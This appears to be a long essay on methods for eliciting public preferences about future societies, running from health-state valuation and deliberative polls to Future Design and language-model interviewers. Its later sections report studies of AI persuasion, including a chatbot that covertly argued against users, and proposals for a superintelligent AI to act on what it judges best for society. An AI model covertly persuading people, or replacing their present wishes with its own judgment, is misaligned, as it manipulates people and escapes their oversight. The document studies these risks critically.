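In discussing transformative experiences, Paul argued that people can't know what an unfamiliar life will be like. The dialysis study found, more specifically, that people's errors mostly ran in one direction. Researchers can look for this kind of bias and perhaps correct it.

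### Whether patients or the public should supply the values

The main argument for asking patients, rather than the public, how bad an illness is is that patients know what their illness is like, while the public often gets it wrong. If the public overestimates how bad one condition is but judges another accurately, a health service that relies on public values will spend too much on the first.

NICE nevertheless requires values from a representative sample of the public. One argument for this is that everyone pays for the service and anyone may come to need it. Another is that adaptation can hide a real loss. If patients' moods were all that mattered, preventing paralysis would hardly count as a benefit, because many people with paraplegia report moods close to normal. Loewenstein and Ubel reject this conclusion and point out that patients do too. When they and their colleagues asked colostomy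 patients how much of a ten-year life they would give up for normal bowel function, the median answer was 18 months. This implies a value of 0.85 for life with a colostomy, even though the patients' moods were similar to other people's. In an earlier study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

The dispute is partly about whom to ask and partly about what to ask. Patients can report good moods and still say, when asked about trade-offs, that they lose a great deal by being ill.

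Loewenstein and Ubel think this is because people care about more than mood, including what they can do and whether their lives have meaning. They cite a study in which people compared two imaginary patients who each spent their last month in intensive care. The median respondent would shorten a patient's life by 8.3 months to give them better pain relief, more control over their surroundings and treatment, and support for their family during that last month. Multiplying quality by time can't produce this answer, because even raising a month from the lowest possible value, −1, to full health would be worth only two months.

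But Riis and colleagues found that dialysis patients overestimated how happy good health would have made them, so some patients who say they would give up years of life for good health may be expecting happiness they wouldn't get. A researcher could tell patients how healthy people's moods compare with their own and then repeat the time trade-off. If patients would still give up years, that would be better evidence that they value health for reasons other than happiness.

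Using patients' values wouldn't always help patients. This table treats the two 1978 ratings as if they were EQ-5D values.

| | Healthy people's value (0.39) | Patients' value (0.56) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten extra years of life on dialysis | 3.9 QALYs | 5.6 QALYs |
| Ten years in full health instead of on dialysis | 6.1 QALYs | 4.4 QALYs |

The patients' higher rating strengthens the case for keeping them alive but weakens the case for curing them, while the public's lower rating has the opposite effects. A charity for kidney patients would therefore have reason to prefer the patients' rating when NICE considers dialysis and the public's rating when it considers a cure.

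Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that valuations should draw on both mood and choice, in a combination that depends on the decision. One way to combine them is to let the public make the trade-offs after learning what patients' lives are like.

### Asking people to think about adaptation first

Ubel, Loewenstein and their colleagues asked people to recall good and bad events from their own lives, and to consider whether their feelings about those events had grown stronger or weaker over time and had lasted as long as they had expected. After this exercise, people gave higher ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, to quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg.

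The researchers then tested whether the exercise also changed people's choices. They randomly assigned participants to do the exercise or skip it, and to answer either a time trade-off or a standard gamble, which asks what risk of death a person would accept for a cure. Each participant considered paraplegia, a colostomy, a lower-leg amputation or chronic pain. The exercise had no significant effect on either measure for any of the four conditions.

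Loewenstein and Ubel infer that people still want to avoid disability after they realise that they would be fairly happy with it. If so, the trade-off is stable in a useful sense, because people stick to it after learning a relevant fact that many overlook. However, the exercise may have revealed the answer the researchers expected, and a rating is easier to adjust than an offer to give up years of life. Participants may also not have connected what they had just learned with the next question. Remembering how one got over a divorce also conveys little about paraplegia. A stronger test would show people the moods that patients recorded during an ordinary week, let them question several patients, and then ask for both a rating and a trade-off.

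### From states of health to whole societies

Governments that want to use preferences about described worlds could copy several parts of this system. Analysts can update the public's values without running new trials, or update the trial evidence without asking the public again. Participants practise before their answers count, and independent experts check the interviews while there is still time to retrain the interviewers. Before adopting the new values, NICE also examined which past decisions they would have affected. A government could do the same with a new survey of preferred futures, which might expose values that nobody would accept after seeing the consequences.

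The measurement itself is harder to copy for future worlds. Describing an illness with five short answers leaves out much of what matters about it, and a society has many more features that matter. A statistical model could estimate the values of thousands of worlds from people's valuations of a few dozen, but it would have to let the value of one feature depend on the others. For example, a 24-hour working week is worth more to someone who can pay the rent on 24 hours' wages.

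The time trade-off also depends on two fixed points, full health and death. For societies, the equivalents would be a perfect society and one exactly as bad as having no society, and nobody knows what either would be. Without such fixed points, averaging different people's scores is difficult to justify. Even in health, as Cheng and colleagues note, critics doubt that different people's values can be compared and added up.

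People may also want one thing for themselves and another for the country. In the time trade-off, they think about their own health. According to OHE, when researchers ask how the health service should spend money on end-of-life care, many people favour improving the quality of the remaining time over prolonging it. Yet the new value set tends to favour treatments that prolong life. An interviewer who asks people which world they would like to live in should also ask which one the country should aim for.

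The biggest difference is that healthy people's predictions can be compared with patients' reports, whereas nobody has lived in the Britain of 2060. Researchers can still check predictions about parts of it. They could ask people who work 45 hours a week how they would feel after five years of working 24, and measure the moods of people who already work 24. The dialysis patients' mistake suggests that some would expect too much from the change, and the healthy people's mistake suggests that those who dread it would expect too little. If the errors were large, interviewers could show the measured moods to the next group of respondents before asking them to choose a world.

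## Group deliberation and taking the role of future people

In health valuation studies, people judge states of health alone or with an interviewer who mainly asks questions. In a group, people can question experts and meet those whose lives a proposal would change. The woman who prefers a 24-hour working week might talk to a care worker who dreads it, and learn something that no written description mentioned. She might also give in because the care worker is more forceful. Researchers who use groups therefore need to know why people changed their minds as well as how many did.

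### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin's deliberative poll is a standard format for such discussions. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe the version that runs by video on a Stanford University platform:

1. Polling firms recruit a sample meant to match the population and pay people for their time. The organisers randomly assign them either to deliberate or to join a control group that only answers the surveys.
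2. Both groups answer a first survey before seeing any material. They rate each proposal from 0 to 10 or say that they have no opinion.
3. The people who will deliberate receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They join random groups of 5 to 12 and discuss three to six proposals. Software manages the queue of speakers and gives each one up to 45 seconds at a time.
5. Each group writes and ranks questions, which a panel of experts answers in front of all the groups. Group discussions and expert sessions usually alternate.
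6. Both groups answer the survey again. Participants do so after the last expert session.

When Stanford CDDRL, which houses his laboratory, announced the results of a 2023 poll on AI chatbots, Fishkin said they revealed the public's "considered judgments". He calls them considered because participants had weighed the pros and cons and questioned experts with competing views. He can attribute them to the public only if participants resemble the people who didn't take part. If they do, the survey taken after deliberation estimates what the whole country would think after the same preparation.

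Many people drop out before the final survey. *Deliberating AI in India* (Serban) reports that, for a later poll in India, 1,068 people answered the baseline survey and 271 completed the survey after deliberating. Organisers can check whether participants match the population in age, education and initial opinions, but it is harder to check whether people willing to spend hours discussing technology with strangers are also unusually open to persuasion.

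In *People Shaping AI*, Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says it wants the results to provide "durable steers" for companies, but a survey taken at the end of the event can't show whether opinions last.

### What discussion changes

The control group is useful because people's answers change even when they only take a survey twice. Goyal and colleagues studied two polls that Stanford ran with the technology company Meta: a 2022 poll on safety in virtual worlds, with about 6,300 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll on chatbots. Opinions in the control groups consistently moved closer together between the two surveys, while the opinions of people who deliberated moved closer together on some questions and further apart on others. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of eighty papers, in which roughly half the studies found that discussion increased polarisation and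 half found that it reduced it.

The spread of opinion does not show who changed their mind. In this invented example, three people's second answers are 4, 5 and 6 in both cases, but in case 2 the person most opposed at first ends as the strongest supporter.

| | First survey | Second survey, case 1 | Second survey, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Cara | 8 | 6 | 5 |

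Goyal and colleagues measured this reshuffling with Kendall's τ (tau), a statistic that compares every pair of people. Ignoring ties, τ is the number of pairs who keep their order minus the number who swap, divided by the total number of pairs. In case 1 all three pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In case 2 only Ben and Cara keep theirs, so τ is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33. Participants had a lower τ than the control group on 97% of questions in the 2022 poll and 93% in the 2023 poll.

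A low τ may indicate that people reconsidered their views instead of all drifting towards the average, but group pressure could produce the same result. If confident supporters dominate one group and confident opponents dominate another, people who began with identical views will leave with different ones.

To find out what moved people, Goyal and colleagues had a language model classify 6,232 statements from a 2021 event at American colleges, where 617 people talked in 116 groups. When members of a group voiced more support for a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move further toward it. The same was true, to a slightly lesser degree, of members who hadn't spoken on the subject. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with reasons and examples, which suggests that people responded to arguments, not only to pressure. It was no stronger when speakers introduced new points.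 The study is observational, so some groups may have voiced support because their members were already changing their minds.

A participant's final opinion may therefore depend partly on who else was in the group. This matters less for the average of a hundred random groups, because persuasive supporters in some will tend to offset persuasive opponents in others. An unbalanced briefing is a bigger problem because every group reads it. Stanford has outside advisers check its briefings for balance. It could also vary the briefing between groups, as researchers can vary lessons.

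### Judging AI agents

In October 2024 Stanford and Meta held deliberative polls on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that about 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 more in control groups. The participants considered nineteen proposals, including ways for agents to remember what users had done, respond to emotions in a "human-like" way, and help with users' relationships.

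Participants preferred agents that let them choose what to remember over agents that remembered things by default. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions and to be open about the tasks they had completed. They were more willing to let an agent help with a relationship if the other person knew about it. In India, approval for letting users select and update what an agent remembers rose by 17.9%, the largest increase of any proposal there.

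Countries differed more over whether agents should remember past behaviour by default. Tsoi reports in *Comparing African Voices on AI* that, after deliberation, 83% of Nigerians but only 58% of South Africans supported this. Pooling the two samples would hide the difference.

Some general opinions about AI changed too. Fewer people agreed that AI would make people feel less lonely or that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents save companies time and help people be creative. Most of these opinions are predictions about what AI does rather than preferences. Participants also learned some facts about AI, but Stanford CDDRL says they still found the more technical points difficult, including "hallucinations", the false or nonsensical statements that AI systems sometimes produce.

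Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the participating countries supports a "vision for personalized AI". The forum's guiding question was how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences, which assumes that people want such agents. To learn whether they do, the organisers could have described one world where agents know their users well and another where agents know nothing about them, and asked participants which would be better to live in.

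After criticism of its forums, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results, report back to participants and support independent researchers who analyse the data. These changes make it easier to see whether the company acts on the answers, but they don't give outsiders a say in choosing the question.

### Outcomes or means?

Most of the nineteen proposals were about how a product should work, so participants may have judged them as means to something else they wanted. A participant who wants to choose what her agent remembers may value that control for its own sake, or may want it only because she expects companies to leak or sell the information.

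In a November 2025 poll, 503 people in India and the United States favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to get the user's approval before the final step. Many of them seem to have objected to the possible damage rather than to a machine handling their money. If so, they wanted approval as a way to prevent damage, and a safer agent might make it unnecessary.

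Other polls ask about means from the start. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 Americans and another 52 people from Colorado considered proposals from that state's AI law, including the legal duties of companies that build or use predictive systems. Answering well requires a view about how companies would react to those duties. By contrast, Fan, Lee and Siu, in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries of AI and Its Associated Factors*, used the 2023 chatbot data to look for the futures that people wanted. They found that people wanted consent and privacy, and wanted to avoid rights violations and AI replacing human contact. But they inferred these futures statistically from answers to other questions, so the participants never compared them.

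A poll on AI glasses came closer to asking about a future. In November 2025, 319 Americans considered who should decide what the glasses capture, first today and then in a world ten years from now where many people wear them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the share who supported each option.

| | Now, before | Now, after | In ten years, before | In ten years, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
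| Glasses capture only what the user tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 74.1% | 82.6% |
| Glasses choose, but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.9% | 40.5% |
| Glasses choose without asking | 18.2% | 16.0% | 21.8% | 16.2% |

Setting the scenario in the future made little difference. Many participants expected the technology to be better at operating on its own in ten years, yet only 16% supported glasses that choose without asking. This suggests that they had reasons besides doubts about today's products. Some worried about bystanders who had not agreed to be recorded, and others about losing their independence or their ability to think critically. But the future version added only that glasses are common. Participants had to guess what the law would be and who could see the recordings, so some may have imagined today's world with more people wearing glasses.

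Many answers were also new opinions rather than revised ones. Opposition under current conditions to glasses that choose without asking rose from 55% to 73%, while the share with no answer fell from 13% to 4%. People who started without a view could therefore account for about half the rise. The report's before-and-after tables cover only participants, so they don't show how much the control group changed.

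Participants learned definitions better than how the technology works. The share who could identify an accurate description of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who could define hallucinations rose from 38% to 55%. The share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% before the event to 13% afterwards.

How much this ignorance matters depends on the question. Someone who doesn't know what data a language model uses can still know that she wants the final say over what her glasses record. She is less able to judge whether a particular permission setting would give her that control. The results are therefore stronger evidence that people want control than that they have found the right way to get it.

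The ratings don't show how much people would give up for that control either, because participants rated each option separately and could support conflicting ones. After deliberation, 68% agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, and 39% agreed that governments should decide. A fifth of participants said that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab doesn't report whether those participants' opinions changed more than others'.

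### Designing an energy system together

*Creating a National Citizen Engagement Process for Energy Policy* (Pidgeon, Demski and colleagues, 2014) describes how a British project that ran from 2010 to 2013 let people assemble a future themselves instead of rating proposals one at a time. The project's designers wanted participants to consider the whole energy system, because a person who considers nuclear power alone may reject it without thinking about what would replace it.

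They first interviewed scientists, policymakers and environmental organisations and reviewed published scenarios so they could offer plausible options. They then held six one-day workshops, each with 11 or 12 people. Three were in London, Edinburgh and Cardiff, and three were in places with local experience of coal, nuclear power or wind farms. Small groups designed an energy system for 2050 with the my2050 tool, then discussed accounts of "a day in the life" of an ordinary person in different energy futures. Finally, the team surveyed 2,441 people across Britain; this survey included the experiment with example futures.

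Accounts of daily life help people understand a described world. A slider setting for home heating means little to someone until they read about getting dressed in a cooler bedroom. Pidgeon and colleagues also observe that people in such exercises often talk less about a technology than about who will run it and how well it will be regulated. Descriptions that list only technologies therefore tend to fail the coverage test.

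Participants chose different mixes of technology but often gave similar reasons. The project's researchers traced these reasons to a set of shared values, including avoiding waste, protecting nature, keeping energy secure and affordable, ensuring fairness, and preserving personal autonomy. Participants also cared about the direction of change. Many disliked carbon capture because they thought it would prolong dependence on fossil fuels, and they would presumably dislike any other technology that did the same. A government that knows people's reasons can predict their reactions to options that did not exist at the time of the workshops.

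But like other abstract goals, these values don't show how much of one value people would give up for another. The list also depends on how researchers interpreted the conversations of about 70 people. The values are most useful for explaining choices between whole energy systems, where the trade-offs are visible.

Climate Assembly UK worked on the same problem with more people and more time. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it, and its 108 members met over six weekends in the first half of 2020. The organisers selected them by lottery to match the population in age, education, home region and, unusually, how worried they were about climate change. Parliament had already committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050, so members discussed how to reach that target and could not choose a world with a different one.

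Some of their conclusions concern what life would be like, and others concern policy. According to the assembly's report, *The Path to Net Zero* (2020), the roughly one-third of members who considered air travel wanted passenger numbers to rise by 25–50% by 2050, instead of the 65% that forecasters expected. In this group, 80% supported taxes that increase as people fly further and more often. If someone invents a cheap, clean aeroplane, members who wanted the tax only to cut emissions will no longer need it, but those who think it's fair for frequent flyers to pay more may still want it. In the votes on electricity, 95% supported offshore wind and 34% supported nuclear power. Here too, it is unclear what members wanted unless we know their reasons.

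### Speaking as a resident of 2050

Members of an assembly can care about people who will be alive in 2050, but nobody has the job of speaking for those people. The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed a method, called Future Design, that gives some participants this job. They become an "imaginary future generation" and discuss present decisions as if they lived decades from now (Saijo, 2018, *Future Design*). Saijo thinks that people can feel happier for giving something up to enrich later generations, and that institutions can be designed to bring this out.

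The clearest controlled evidence comes from a laboratory game in which groups of three stand for successive generations. Each group can take a larger payment that leaves less for the next group, or a smaller payment that leaves the next group no worse off. In an experiment published by Kamijo and colleagues in 2017, groups chose the smaller payment 28% of the time. When one of the three members had the job of representing later groups, they chose it 60% of the time.

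*Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making* (Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues, 2019) describes a version tried by Shahrier and colleagues in which everyone takes both roles. Players first imagined belonging to the next generation and said what they would want the present group to do. They then returned to their own position and chose. If the choice matched the request, it was final. Otherwise, the three members voted. The procedure made players think more about the next group and less about themselves.

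These experiments show that the role can change decisions that cost people real money. But in the game everyone knows that the next group wants more money, whereas the people of 2050 may want things that no participant would think of.

Yahaba, a town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, has used the method for real plans. In early sessions, groups speaking for the present mostly tried to solve current problems, while groups speaking for the future looked for ways to use what the town already had. According to the Future Design Research Center, one of the future groups proposed turning Mount Nansho into a nature park. The Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design* reports that, in interviews six months after a Yahaba experiment, people who had spoken for the future said they had been able to see the big picture and reconcile the interests of both generations. This suggests that the experience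 stayed with them, though people who have put effort into a role have reason to think it was worthwhile.

Hara and colleagues studied a further series of Yahaba sessions in 2017. The organisers wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen residents and took the first 26 who accepted. Four groups each discussed either public housing or public facilities in 2050, in three sessions of two and a half hours. In January they spoke as themselves. In February they imagined travelling to 2050 at their current age, and wore festival coats called *happi* to remind them to speak for the generation living then. In March they could take either standpoint or both, but had to give reasons for their proposals and advice to later residents.

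After each session they rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that various things were serious problems for the town.

| | January, as themselves | February, as residents of 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare | 4.62 | 4.39 |
| Finances | 4.23 | 4.43 |
| Population | 4.00 | 4.48 |

Welfare went from the most serious of the three problems to the least serious. Hara and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to debts and a shrinking population when they imagine inheriting them. The groups' written priorities also changed. In January they focused on the buildings themselves, in February on the quality of life of the people using them, and in March on the wider community.

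The evidence is weak. The effects on several answers were only marginally significant, and only 20 of the 26 participants filled in the last questionnaire. All four groups took the roles in the same order, so part of the change could come from discussing the same subject again. The role may also have changed how participants understood the questions. Agreement that "the people of today" are responsible for the issues rose from 3.25 in February to 4.00 in March, but someone pretending to live in 2050 might take "today" to mean 2050. A better test would have half the groups speak as themselves in every session and would state which year each question refers to.

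In March, 14 of the 20 people gave equal scores for how much they had thought from the present standpoint and from the future one. Hara and colleagues take this as a sign that the two standpoints can coexist within one person. The equal scores could also arise because some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

Even a better test would be hard to interpret, because the organisers told participants to advocate for the people of 2050. Participants who did so were following instructions. Their own preferences are clearer after the role ends, so the March session is more informative than the February one. Researchers could also ask other groups to speak for the town's poorest present residents. If that moved people's final choices just as far in another direction, the results would depend heavily on which role the organisers had picked.

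Taking the role can make people notice later generations, but it doesn't reveal what those generations will value. Participants in Yahaba kept their current age, and presumably their current tastes. The United Nations University reports that young people who imagine 2050 typically mention new technology such as flying cars, and that older people often do better in the role. The future world a group speaks for therefore depends on the group's members. In the example of compact world S and scattered world T, each population prefers the world it grew up in, so a role-taker would have to decide which childhood to imagine before saying what the residents want.

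Yahaba later held sessions on its water supply, where participants proposed raising water rates, and the town did so. Their willingness to pay is better evidence of their preferences than agreement on a five-point scale. But households that had sent nobody to the sessions and heard none of the arguments also had to pay the higher rates. Participants may have reached the conclusion their neighbours would have reached with the same preparation. A town can check this before it acts by sending a new random sample of residents the proposal, the participants' reasons and the strongest objections, and asking whether they accept the proposal too.

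## Interviews and summaries produced by language models

A deliberative poll or a town session like Yahaba's needs organisers, moderators and hours of everyone's time, so few people can take part. A questionnaire can reach thousands, but it gives researchers no chance to ask respondents what they meant. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold a separate conversation with each of thousands of people and then summarise what they wrote. The main worry is that they are also very good at changing people's minds.

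Eliciting a reflective preference requires following an open question with questions about the reasons for the answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how an AI model should behave, and treats their short answers as "top of mind" preferences, influenced by things like recent news.

### One conversation, step by step

Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool they call an AI Reflector. Each person first reflects on a question in a private conversation with a language model, and a model then combines everyone's views. It is a proposal rather than a finished system. Applied to the woman who prefers a 24-hour working week, it might go like this:

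1. The interviewer describes two worlds and asks which she would rather see, and why. She chooses the one with the shorter week, because she wants more time with her parents.
2. It asks what she would do with the time and what she would mind losing.
3. She asks whether wages would fall. The interviewer answers from the description, or tells her that the description leaves this open.
4. It shows her the testimony of a care worker who thinks the shorter week would leave patients alone for longer.
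5. It drafts a statement of her view. She changes "I would accept lower pay" to "I would accept up to a tenth less pay". The conversation ends when she agrees that the text says what she means.
6. A model reads everyone's statements and describes where people agree, where they don't, and their reasons.

Letting a participant correct a language model's summary of her views catches many misunderstandings. But approving a well-written summary is easier than noticing what it leaves out, and the summary may be more definite than anything she thought before reading it.

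Revel and Pénigaud compare methods and rate the framing in an ordinary poll as "heavy" and in an AI Reflector as "none", because people can answer the Reflector in their own words. The rating of "none" seems too generous, since someone who has just answered two questions about her parents and none about her income will probably give her parents more weight.

Combining the statements requires further choices, even if everyone's preferences are perfectly clear. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters that applies equally well to three described worlds.

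| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

World A has the most first choices, but B beats A by 9 points to 8 if a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. A summary could accurately report either that most people want A or that B is the only world nobody ranks last.

Revel and Pénigaud conclude that there is no single correct account of what a group wants, so a summary should guide public discussion but never be binding. Voters can see how officials count votes, but nobody can fully trace how a model turned thousands of statements into a page or hold the model responsible for a mistake. People might stop arguing with a system they believe is wiser than they are, and politicians could use a summary to justify what they had already decided. These risks are good reasons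 to publish the summary as a draft and invite objections, particularly from people who think it left them out.

### What existing systems ask about

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements of a group's common ground without interviewing its members. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts a set of statements (32, for example) meant to express common ground. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system revises it. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

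*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that the 5,734 participants preferred these statements to ones by human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterward. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. But the voting-age question is about a law, so the answers are policy preferences. The convergence is also hard to interpret, since people may have found each other's reasons convincing or simply gone along with a fluent text.

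One statement can also hide a disagreement that a government needs to know about. Generative Social Choice, another system that Revel and Pénigaud review, produces several statements. If it writes five statements for 100 people, any 20 who share a view should find at least one that represents them, provided the model correctly predicts what they would endorse. This seems more useful than a consensus for described worlds, because it would show which futures have substantial support. Participants in Generative Social Choice liked statements that a model wrote in one go about as much as those from the full procedure. But in the Habermas Machine, the simulated vote did the most to make the statements popular, so it is unclear how elaborate a procedure a good summary needs.

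The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, built a system that interviews people about their values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), 500 Americans considered how a chatbot should respond to a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan, the interviewer asked what good thing the slogan protected, or about a time when the person had acted on that value. It then wrote an editable "values card" listing what the person pays attention to when choosing well. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

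Klingefjord and colleagues wanted cards to contain only things that people value for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but cares about whether they can have an intimate conversation there. Similarly, it could help to ask the respondent who wants more births what she hopes they would bring.

Participants next read stories about fictional people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether these people had become wiser. Their votes produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links, each leading from one value to another that most voters thought wiser in a given situation. The typical participant took 15 minutes, 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair. But GPT-4 had written the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. To check whether the stories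 swayed the votes, researchers could write an equally appealing story about the opposite change and see whether people endorse that too. The graph also concerns how an AI model should behave, and someone could agree with all of it without having any view about what society should be like in 2060.

A study of migration policy in Germany best shows what a neutral interview adds to a survey. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), Wuttke, Lang and colleagues analysed voice and text interviews with 571 people, lasting about ten minutes each. The interviewer had instructions to stay neutral and to follow up without steering. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, had fairly similar average positions (5.2 and 6.6) on an 11-point scale from making immigration easier to restricting it. But social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters.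 A government that knew only the scores would miss this difference in their reasons.

About half of what people said was bare claims and judgements, and they seldom cited evidence. Neutral questions therefore seem to get people to describe their existing views in more detail, but not to test them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes longer, 45-minute voice interviews that also followed a fixed script to limit the interviewer's influence. Participants then saw predictions of their positions on policy issues and voted on proposals that a model had written from the interviews.

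An AI Reflector would go further by offering facts and opposing views. People need these to reconsider, but they also give the interviewer more influence over the answer. None of the systems described here has been tested doing this for a choice between whole societies.

### Predicting a preference instead of asking for it

The Habermas Machine already predicts how people would vote on statements they haven't read. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, fills in missing votes in a similar way, with a reported accuracy of 75–80%. Revel and Pénigaud also cite an experiment by Park and colleagues (2024), in which models given long interviews with people predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced those answers two weeks later.

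Averages like these can hide differences between groups. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that models predicted people's choices between pairs of policy proposals more accurately when those people were younger, more liberal or more educated. If a government replaced interviews with these predictions, it would misread older, more conservative and less educated citizens more often.

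These systems also mostly predict what people would say now, which is much easier than predicting what they would say after reflection. Suppose 80 out of 100 people keep their first preference after a long interview. A model that predicts nobody will change their mind is right 80% of the time without having learned anything about reflection. A useful test would compare the model's predictions with the eventual choices of only the 20 people who changed.

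Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described a far more ambitious form of prediction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He began with someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense this person wants box B. Yudkowsky suggested that a future superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

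Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolating what people would want resembles ideal-adviser theories of a person's good, except that a machine would do the idealising and then act on the result. He recognised that the extrapolation might be very uncertain, or might end so far from people's present views that they could not understand it. An interviewee can read her statement and reject it, but she has no comparable way to check a prediction of what she would want after years of thought, so Revel and Pénigaud's case against binding results applies even more strongly to such predictions.

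Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn ran surveys in 2022 and 2023 on whether people would accept being governed by what they would want on reflection. The 2023 survey asked 1,000 Americans what instructions an AI smarter than humans should follow as an assistant, a government adviser or a robot. The most popular option was to consider many possible outcomes and choose whatever the AI believed best for society. The next two, about equally popular, were to ask a wide range of people what they prefer and to do what users would do if they had a very long time to think. Following users' present values ranked lower, and following the AI company's wishes came last.

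These are preferences about the rules an AI should follow, and they may depend on an optimistic guess that the rules will favor one's own views. In the 2022 surveys, people considered seven ways to settle moral disagreements, including democracy, long reflection and debate between well-meaning experts, and on average they expected every one to arrive at the view they already held. People with opposing views cannot all be right about this if a procedure gives everyone the same answer. Respondents mostly still accepted the procedures when told to suppose that the result went against them on abortion, which suggests some willingness to defer. However, they did not agree that the outcome would be good if smart, benevolent AIs replaced the people deciding. Respondents gave up nothing by endorsing a procedure in a survey, and they had not thought at length about whether to trust reflection.

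### How far a conversation can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an AI interviewer could change the opinions it measures. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first two, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model arguing for it, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved in favour of the proposal than those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

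| Who argued for the proposal | Approximate shift, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13–14 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

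The limited AI did no better than the coached debaters, which suggests that AI's advantage comes largely from supplying a lot of information quickly. This is awkward for AI Reflectors, because supplying information is one of their purposes. Short replies would reduce the interviewer's influence but also give people less to think about.

Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, whereas an interviewer would be told to be neutral. Gentle questioning can still influence people, though. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI, all of which changed people's attitudes. One of them asked reflective questions so that people would convince themselves (PsyPost, *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, 2026). Across the experiment, attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points on average. An interviewer may therefore have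 influenced a respondent's choice even if the transcript is full of open-ended questions.

Covert influence in everyday use seems much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another behaved normally for eight weeks, after which the user had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

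| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. This reassurance doesn't extend to elicitation, because researchers recruit people to concentrate on one question and discuss it at length. Such an interview is much more like the conversation that moved opinion by 21 points than like eight weeks of ordinary use. A neutral interviewer should have a smaller effect, but these experiments can't show how much smaller.

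A conversation can also change how sure people are. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that personalised conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those views failed. Lower confidence may be appropriate for someone who has just learned that a question is harder than she thought. But she would then look undecided in a survey about futures, even though she had a clear preference the day before.

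### Controls that separate reflection from persuasion

An interviewer can change someone's mind without doing anything wrong. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The interview has worked if the woman gives up the shorter week because she learns that her parents would lose care visits, but not if the interviewer left out an equally relevant fact that would have led her to keep her preference.

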